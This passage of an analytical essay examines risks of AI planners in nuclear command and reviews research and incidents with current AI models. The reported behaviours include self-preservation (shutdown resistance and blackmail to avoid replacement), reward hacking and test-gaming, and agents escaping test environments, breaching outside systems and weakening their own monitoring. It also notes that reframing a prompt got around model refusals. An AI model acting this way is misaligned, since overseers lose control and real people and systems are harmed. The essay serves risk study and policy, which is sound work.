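The locks and codes on nuclear weapons reflect the dangers that people understood in the 1960s, such as theft and forged orders, rather than the danger of an authorised machine that follows its instructions to a terrible result. This is a reason to add other controls rather than give up on controls. Wiener helped to make the danger of such machines widely known, but designers may still overlook the particular form it takes. For example, a team that guards carefully against an unjustified missile launch might not think to guard against a cyberattack that leads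 the enemy to launch.

### Controls that make things worse

Access controls that keep out intruders can also keep out someone trying to prevent a disaster. Suppose missile crews accept only orders with a valid code, including orders to stand down, and the government has given the planner the codes in case the country's leaders die. If an officer without a code discovers that the planner is about to strike, the crews will reject his order to stop, just as they would reject a forged order from an enemy.

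Designers could make a launch easier to stop than to start, for instance by letting any one of 50 officers stop it. If each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly stopping a legitimate launch, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will. A government that relies on its nuclear threat might consider this risk too high.

The default when nobody answers also matters. A broken communications link leaves missiles in their silos if a launch needs approval, but causes a launch if the missiles fire unless someone sends a veto. If links failed in 1% of crises, a force that retaliated by default would start a nuclear war in 1% of crises even if nobody had attacked. A force that needed approval might instead fail to retaliate after a real attack.

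The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly also required signs of nuclear explosions, so a broken link alone would not have triggered it. This requirement greatly reduces the danger, but the sensors can be wrong. An article in War on the Rocks calls an autonomous American nuclear command system "a recipe for disaster" and says the case for one is too optimistic about what future automated systems will be able to do.

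Human decisions can also be nearly automatic. Blair described plans to launch before enemy missiles arrive as "going to war by checklist", with little room for human error or a technical fault. Lewis wasn't sure that "hair trigger" was a helpful name for this, but agreed that it was right to worry about how commanders perform under great stress. An AI planner would fit easily into such a procedure, since its recommendation could become one more item on the checklist.

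### Fewer people who can refuse

A valid order can still fail if the people who receive it refuse to carry it out. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) examines what happens when machines replace those people.

Torges describes an army as a network in which each level turns its orders into smaller orders for the level below. An order to take and hold an island becomes many instructions about where to steer a ship, when to prepare a landing craft and which target to attack. This works only because people usually obey, but they also have a little room for judgement. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal, so a corrupt order from the top doesn't automatically spread through the whole army.

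Perfectly loyal machines would remove this protection. Torges says machines have already begun to replace people at the lowest level. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones, which do the work of human wingmen who could have hesitated or refused. The next step is a lead drone that receives a broad task, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divides it among the other drones. The human then gives orders only to the lead drone.

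If automation continued all the way up the chain of command, one person would command a fully automated force. Torges calls that position a single point of failure, because anyone or anything that took control of it would control the whole force. The risk grows long before that point, as fewer positions control a decisive share of the force, because a handful of positions is much easier to compromise than a thousand.

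Suppose an atrocity needs the cooperation of ten commanders, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. Replacing eight of them with machines that never refuse raises it to 64%, and replacing all ten raises it to 100%. No single replacement looks very dangerous, because each one makes the chance only 1.25 times what it was before.

Torges lists three ways such a concentration of control could go wrong. An outside enemy could hack the few positions that hold this control. An insider could use them to stage a coup. The AI systems in the network could make catastrophic mistakes, or could be misaligned and use their position to disempower the government. The planner would be a misaligned system, although it could cause harm without trying to disempower anyone.

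Armed forces could avoid the problem by automating less, but Torges expects the concentration to arise as a by-product of seeking more capability at lower cost. Machines don't get tired or freeze under fire, and a country whose rival automates may feel forced to do the same.

Torges points out that nuclear command has long had a similar problem, since it puts overwhelming force in the hands of a few people. Nuclear states developed three kinds of safeguard in response, and he suggests that armed forces could adapt them for military AI. The last column of the table applies them to a planner that already has launch authority.

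| Safeguard | How it works | Who has reason to adopt it | Effect on the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Cryptographic authentication and hardened systems ensure that the force acts only on genuine orders | The commander, since it keeps others from taking control | None, because its orders are genuine |
| Containment | No position can reach too much of the force, and the force has no single shared weakness | The commander, since one breach won't cost him everything | Makes any strike smaller |
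| Soundness of command | Several parties must agree to use the force, or those below may refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality | Mainly people whom a bad order would endanger, since it constrains the commander | Can stop the strike |

Containment may prevent an attack as well as limit its damage. In the crisis, the planner strikes because a full attack scores 0.95 and waiting scores 0.80. If it controls only a tenth of the missiles, many more enemy missiles will survive, and striking might score only 0.40, so the planner waits. This protection weakens if a better planner learns to disarm the enemy with fewer missiles.

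Soundness of command is the only one of these safeguards that deals directly with a bad purpose. Torges says that it often meets resistance because the commander typically has to agree to a limit on his own power. This is a serious obstacle to restraining a president, but less of one to restraining the planner, because a president who would never accept a veto over his own orders has every reason to want one over the planner's. The exception is an arrangement for retaliating after the president's death, when someone else would have to hold the veto.

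Machines could also refuse orders. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, uses the term "agentic refusal" for a computer system's rejection of an instruction that conflicts with a higher goal. Chatbots already do this when asked how to make mustard gas, and he expects complex autonomous weapons to be capable of it too. A missile that refused unlawful orders could block the planner's strike. But if its designers made the planner's objective the higher goal, it might refuse an officer's order to stand down.

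### Petrov's false alarm

Governments have mostly responded by promising human control, which is only as good as the judgement of the person who approves. The best-known example of good judgement is from the night of 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early warning satellites. The computers indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

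Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged the 1983 missile warning to be false, had little evidence to go by. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had put the chances that the attack was real at about even. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missiles.

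The Petrov case shows that a person can reject a machine's conclusion by using information that the machine doesn't have. It also shows that the outcome can depend on who is on duty, since another officer might have passed on the warning. It doesn't prove that a human in the loop prevents nuclear war, though people often cite it as proof. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as a real attack.

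Petrov had to recognize a false missile warning. An officer reviewing the planner's recommendations would face a different problem, because the planner could be right about every missile and still recommend a terrible strike. In one way his job would be easier, since he wouldn't need to doubt the radar to see that killing 20 million people to reduce a 3% risk to 1.5% is monstrous. But he would need to know how many people the strike would kill, and the planner's objective gives it no reason to tell him.

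### Automation bias

Petrov's distrust of a new system was unusually helpful. Research on automation bias suggests that people often trust automated systems too much. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched the gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, these students missed it 41% of the time, while students with no aid missed it 3% of the time. Students with the aid also often followed its advice when it was wrong, even though the gauges contradicted it.

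Those were students doing an unfamiliar task, but similar things happen in war. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in the Gulf classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The rules required a person to approve the shot, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They approved it, and the missile killed both airmen.

The bias also varies with experience of AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or from AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Training could therefore help, though a short course might leave officers at the stage where over-reliance is most likely.

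Years of relying on AI may also weaken the skills an officer needs to disagree with it. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop intuition through practice, and that automation bias replaces their judgement with deference. It warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who share the same models lose the variety of thought that would help them notice what the models miss. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that autonomy is most useful when decisions have to be fast or communications are down, which is also when operators are most prone to automation bias and no human fail-safe is available.

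Explanations of the system's recommendations might help. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that a commander who doesn't understand why a system recommended a strike can't meaningfully authorise it. Yet the planner could give an accurate explanation by showing that a first strike raises the chance of a day without missiles from 97% to 98.5%. The officer would understand the recommendation and might find it persuasive, but he would also need to ask what the calculation left out.

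### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led to an American military operation against a Chinese ship (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). An intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, saying that the ship was in the Middle East and carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the material on board.

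The military planned to intercept the ship. According to CNN's account, reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the planned operation, and found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

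No AI system had any authority in this case, but the chatbot's mistake still got past the analyst and the people who planned the operation. Adding more readers does little good if they all trust the same document, and many who read this report probably didn't know to be wary of it, since officials had to dig to discover that a chatbot was involved.

The incident is also evidence for human checking, because officials found the mistake before anyone boarded the ship. But they had time to check, whereas the decision to launch nuclear weapons under attack may take less than ten minutes. CNN's account relies on anonymous sources and can't show how often people catch such mistakes. According to several US officials cited by the Jerusalem Post, different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, which probably makes the rate harder to determine.

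The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. The interviews raised the concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other new technologies can make the information behind a decision less reliable. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Decision Support Systems* calls AI systems that advise people a neglected source of military AI risk.

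Some military writers would rely less on last-minute approval. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that people have the most control when they design a system, and that real-time oversight can't reliably rescue a bad design. Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) similarly proposes that human choices guide a system from the start. This is sensible, but it relies more on the people who write the objective. They may have left out something important, and an officer's approval is valuable because it gives someone a chance to notice the omission.

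### Controls that could work

The simplest control is to leave out the connection between the planner and the launch systems. The planner can receive radar data and display recommendations, but it can't send anything to a missile. A person has to read the recommendations, decide whether to act on them, and give any order through a separate system. This would make an unauthorised launch much harder, although Stuxnet showed that separation from the internet isn't perfect protection. Cutting the planner's connections to other networks as well would take away its ability to carry out a cyberattack.

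After that, the planner can cause a strike only by persuading people, so who approves its advice and what they know matter a great deal. On the earlier figures, the chance that two of three officers approve a wrong order is 2.8%. Suppose that 5% of wrong orders come with a briefing so misleading that it convinces everyone who reads it. The chance then rises to about 7.7%, and adding more officers who read the same briefing could not bring it below 5%.

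Officers who are meant to approve a strike independently therefore need independent information. The American warning system already requires independent sources for facts about missiles, and a government could require them for estimates of a strike's consequences. One officer might read the planner's analysis, while another read a separate estimate of deaths in every country and of what the enemy would do over the following month. The second estimate could reveal the submarines' retaliation in hour 30. If another AI system wrote that estimate, the system would have to differ enough from the planner to avoid making the same omissions.

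The ten-minute deadline applies when enemy missiles are already on the way. Officials may have more time to consider a first strike, the planner's most dangerous recommendation, because no missile has been launched yet. A government could keep a fast procedure for retaliation and require six hours of deliberation and several approvals for any first strike. The chance of an enemy attack during those six hours would be less than 1% on the tense day and about 5% in the crisis, when officials would be much more impatient. A government that had promised never to strike first would lose nothing by the delay.

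AI could strengthen some of these checks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that advances in AI could improve how they process and verify information. Better warning would have helped Petrov, but it would not stop a planner from recommending a strike when the warning data are correct.

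Nuclear states can also look for weaknesses before a crisis through fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of nuclear systems and the systems connected to them. The reviews aim to make these systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for these reviews in every country with nuclear weapons.

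A review has led to stricter launch controls before. In 1990 the US Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney, set up a review led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. At the time, American missile submarines carried everything their crews needed for a launch. The review recommended also requiring a code from outside the submarine, and the Navy had made the change by 1997.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI makes new reviews urgent because it may undermine the assumptions behind the old ones. Earlier reviewers assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. AI is also entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, so a review that looked only at the launch system would miss much of AI's influence. A review team would need both AI developers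 and nuclear operators, because the developers generally don't understand nuclear operations and many operators don't understand advanced AI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that the Pentagon and other US agencies write a standard method for assessing AI in nuclear command systems. The method would apply stricter oversight where a failure could directly cause escalation or weaken deterrence. A shared method would help agencies compare systems and make it harder for an office to approve its own project by a looser standard.

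Reviewers who looked only for malfunctions could still miss the planner's main flaw. The planner behaves as designed, and if the government has given it launch authority, its strike is neither accidental nor formally unauthorised. Reviewers would have to test it in simulated crises and ask whether any sane government would want what it recommends. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever the software changed. The Kirkpatrick review took about two years, and a contractor using AI might produce dozens of new versions in that time.

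## What tests and incidents with current AI systems show

Researchers have run simulated nuclear crises with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Defence agencies have begun to use these models for analysis and planning, so their behaviour in a crisis matters. But they differ from the invented planner in a way that affects how much anyone can learn about it from them.

### Whether current models have a fixed objective

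The planner compares actions by a formula that its programmers wrote, but a language model contains no such formula. Its developers train it to predict text, then adjust it using many signals, such as people's ratings of its answers and automatic checks of the code it writes. When people use the model, nothing calculates a reward for its answers.

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Anthropic's constitution has a similar role for Claude. Users can also change a model's task by typing a new instruction. Premise 1, that the objective leaves out things that matter, therefore applies much less clearly to current models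 than to the planner.

The documents describe what developers want, but training reinforces whatever gets a high score. If an automatic check gives full marks to a program that only appears to work, training makes the model more likely to write such programs, whatever the Model Spec says about honesty. A model trained on thousands of imperfect checks could learn to pursue high scores in some situations and follow its written values in others. Nobody can yet read a model's parameters well enough to rule this out, so most of the evidence comes from watching what models do.

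### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

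On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced its own and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Eight were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly.

Payne reports that models launched tactical nuclear strikes, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of games and threatened strategic nuclear attacks in 76%. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

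| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was, because both of its all-out wars came from random accidents after it had chosen something less extreme. Payne had given any nuclear-level move a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been told at the start that the enemy was about to strike first.

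The 95% figure may also be somewhat too high, because it appears to count every move at or above the level of limited nuclear use. Two of the options above that level are threats against cities, so the figure would include a model that made such a threat without firing anything.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious, much as officers might trust the planner after watching it only on quiet days.

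### How the rules and the menu shape the result

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat against cities counted in full only if someone had already used a nuclear weapon. Fighting reduced both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for civilian deaths. The briefings given to the models also encouraged escalation. One included the claim that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another included an instruction to consider all options.

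The games illustrate premise 1 well because their scoring left out most of what makes nuclear war terrible. They are weaker evidence that the models would choose nuclear weapons under other rules.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models single multiple-choice questions, with no territory to win. The questions about escalation covered 76 scenarios, and each had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

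Part of the gap arises because one rate is per decision and the other is per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, which was Gemini's rate in the multiple-choice test, about 45% of games would include at least one nuclear strike. A system that makes many decisions can therefore be dangerous even if its rate per decision is low. The scoring and briefings probably account for much of the rest of the gap.

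Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% they switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options. Across all models, nuclear threats or use made up 31% of answers when North Korea was deciding and about 10% when the United States was. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by up to eight percentage points.

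A system that maximised a fixed formula would give the same answer each time unless two options tied. The inconsistency is therefore evidence that these models don't work like the planner, although the researchers used a setting that lets answers vary. The inconsistency is still worrying, because if two officers asked the same question a minute apart, one might be advised to make a nuclear threat and the other to try diplomacy.

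### A game in which launching always wins

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the planner's situation. Nine models each advised a country that was competing with a neighbour for a resource. Only the model's country had nuclear weapons, and a launch would destroy the neighbour and win the game with no possibility of retaliation. The models were told that the leadership expected to win, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. In one version the country would lose without a launch, in another the two sides were level, and in the third the country was certain to win anyway.

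| Launch rate with English prompts | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 acted as the planner would, launching every time, even when the only gain was certainty. Claude Opus was more like the satisficer described earlier, which strikes only when nothing milder is good enough. But GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the multiple-choice questions, so its behaviour depended heavily on the goal and options it was given.

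The language of the prompt also affected how often some models launched. Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese when its country was already winning. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

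Sonnet's written reasoning suggests why it sometimes didn't launch. In the 30 English runs where its country was already winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 where its reasoning used moral words such as "civilians", and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The prompt contained none of those words, so Sonnet's reasoning included considerations that its instructions left out, which the planner's can't do. Touchent cautions that the moral words may not have caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

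Touchent had to present the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. These refusals are a safeguard that the experiment removed, but the safeguard can't be very strong if a change of framing can get around it.

### Earlier games and simple repairs

Many of these studies build on an earlier experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The experiment tested five models, all now long out of date. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario that began without a conflict, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, an average of 1.2 strikes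 per simulation.

A version of GPT-4 that had not been through safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. It once explained a simulated strike by writing that many countries have such weapons and adding, "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison with trained models suggests that training after the text-prediction stage makes a large difference, and that someone could make a model much more dangerous by removing it.

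Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they asked it, in fewer than 50 words, to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped launching nuclear strikes. They argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

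The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and ten simulations for each prompt, and the study did not measure whether the nations achieved anything besides avoiding escalation. It also shows that these models are far from having a fixed objective, since one added instruction changed their behaviour so much. A hostile or careless official could add an instruction that encourages escalation.

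*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, War on the Rocks, 2026) objects to treating war games between language models as evidence about nuclear crises between people. War games are normally used to study human judgement, and a game between language models shows only how language models behave. The article also suggests that the models escalate because of their training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them.

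If this explanation is right, the models are partly imitating strategists, and training them on more writing about restraint might help. It would not help with the planner, because such training would not change its formula. The crisis games are therefore relevant to premise 1 mainly because they show what models do when people give them a narrow goal. None of these models could improve itself or was connected to a weapon. Such behaviour is most likely to matter in practice if models advise officers who get used to following their advice.

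### Cheating for a higher score

Reward hacking is more direct evidence about proxies because the models pursue a score at the expense of its purpose. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought this might be because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one research task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but instead it found and handed in the answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

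METR tested whether o3 cheated because it misunderstood what users wanted. It asked the model whether its cheating matched the user's intentions, and the model answered no in all ten trials. The model could recognise the purpose of the task and still pursue the score, as the planner is expected to do in the argument.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, has also searched its test records for cheating by models. It treats its counts as minimums because its automatic monitor may miss some cases. In one cybersecurity test, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

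A weaker model would have failed and stopped, so the case supports premise 2, that greater capability makes a flawed objective more harmful. It is also relevant to premise 6, about controls, though here the alert worked.

Controls failed more seriously at OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents broke out of their test environment during cybersecurity tests and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report showed that the company had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. A monitoring tool had raised an alert as early as 27 June. The agents also got into other companies' systems, including one belonging to a Modal Labs customer. OpenAI listed reward hacking and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the contributing factors.

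This is the strongest recent evidence for premise 6, because the barriers were real and the company had good reason to maintain them. It is still far from a nuclear launch, since the agents reached commercial systems through the internet, whereas launch equipment is separate from the internet and also requires codes and people. But a military organisation could easily make the same mistake of ignoring a monitor's alert.

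OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one task for a very long time. Persistence helps such a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that the tests before its release had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

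The episode fits the milder version of premise 4, in which capability grows faster than people can check it. It is also evidence that people can catch up, at least when the failures are small enough to learn from and the model doesn't change itself in the meantime.

### Resistance to shutdown

According to premise 3, a system may resist being switched off because it could not then finish its task. In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested this with simple maths problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how a model ran a command to get each new question and learned, partway through the problems, that the next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

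Some models interfered with the script despite instructions to allow the shutdown, in certain conditions as often as 97% of the time. Avoiding shutdown only let them answer a few more easy questions.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations but doubts that this supports much larger conclusions. Most of the results for twelve of the models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance. Skipping a script during a maths test is also very different from resisting shutdown when the model's actions are about to cause a catastrophe, and the paper calls for separate evidence that future systems would do that. It also questions whether the experiments show much about cases where the request and the reasons for it are both clear.

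Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) offered another explanation. The models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and may have guessed wrongly about which mattered more. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, o3 and another OpenAI model complied every time.

This explanation works for those two models, but Palisade found that some others still resisted after clearer instructions. Even where it works, a model that puts finishing its task ahead of allowing shutdown whenever the wording is unclear could be dangerous, since instructions in a crisis are often hurried. Clearer instructions also wouldn't remove the planner's incentive, which doesn't come from a misunderstanding.

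According to ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The behavior would be weak evidence for premise 3 if the agents weakened the monitoring only to remove an obstacle, and much stronger evidence if they did it to avoid correction. In either case the overseers lose sight of the agents, so the disclosure is also relevant to premise 6.

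### Harming people to finish a task

Some researchers have tested models in situations where they could protect themselves or their goals only by harming someone. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

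The scenario was highly artificial. The researchers had deliberately closed off milder responses, and they had shown the model the affair among only a few other emails, so it may have treated the affair as a hint about how the story should continue. They acknowledged both problems and said they had seen no such blackmail in real use. The experiment shows that the models could reason their way to serious harm when it served a goal, but the rates are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

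AISI (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test at the institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project that had nothing to do with the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, into accepting the code. The attack caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. That would make the attack the result of a factual mistake. However, Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

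The second finding is more relevant to premise 1, because a model that can describe the harm and still attacks doesn't lack information. The planner is an extreme case of this. Mythos 5 still differs from the planner in important ways. Its misconduct varied from run to run, nobody had given it the goal of harming the project, and it could not rewrite itself.

Newer models have done better. Anthropic tested several in a sandbox (a closed test environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2. The more capable models misbehaved less, while premise 2 would suggest the opposite if developers never corrected the objective. Developers do correct it, which may explain the improvement.

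XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested.

### Models that suspect a test

Newer models often remark in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic, too, says that this suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

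The blackmail experiment shows how large the effect could be. In one version, Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. Suppose another model had the same two rates and suspected a test 96% of the time. Its blackmail rate in testing would be

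0.96 × 6.5% + 0.04 × 55.1% ≈ 8.4%.

If Opus 4 then believed every situation in real use was real, its true blackmail rate would be 55.1%, more than six times as high. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether suspecting a test caused the better behaviour. Opus 4 may have been more likely to call a situation real in runs where it was already inclined to blackmail.

Suspicion that a scenario is a test can also make a model behave worse. Someone who knows that a war game is only a game may launch missiles they would never launch in reality, and the same could be true of the models in the crisis simulations. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions had real consequences, but the models may not have believed it, so the high rates of nuclear use in such games could exaggerate the danger.

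Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 concluded that real people were part of a simulation, and acted on that belief. A model that advises on nuclear war would have even more reason to make this mistake, because it would have seen many exercises and no real nuclear wars. In a real crisis, it might recommend a strike because it thought nobody would die.

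If the planner recognised a test and expected the programmers to change its objective after a bad result, holding fire until the test was over would score better under its present formula. This would be a form of goal preservation, and it would undermine the evidence from the 3,000 simulated crises in the discussion of self-improvement. Passing them all would be good evidence only about real crises that the planner couldn't distinguish from the simulated ones.

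Testers can partly get around the problem by studying records of ordinary use, when a model has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI found the failures in its long-running model this way. No such records exist for decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

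## How likely and how large a catastrophe would be

No AI is known to have controlled nuclear weapons, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past accidents. Analysts instead list the steps that could lead to a catastrophe, estimate how likely each step is, and combine these estimates.

### Fault trees

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the nuclear industry developed fault tree analysis, a method for estimating how likely an accident is. A fault tree starts with the accident and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failures joined by an AND gate must all happen, while any one failure under an OR gate is enough. If two independent failures each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of an accident is 1% with an AND gate and 19% with an OR gate.

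Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for how superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, could cause a catastrophe. In their scenario, people create an AI that can improve itself. It produces a series of more intelligent AIs, until one has enough of an advantage to take over the world and uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. This happens only if six conditions all hold.

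| Condition in the fault tree | Closest premise of the argument about the planner |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | 4 (self-improvement) |
| People create an AI that can start the process | 4 |
| Containment fails | 4 and 6 (access controls) |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | 1 (the objective leaves things out) |
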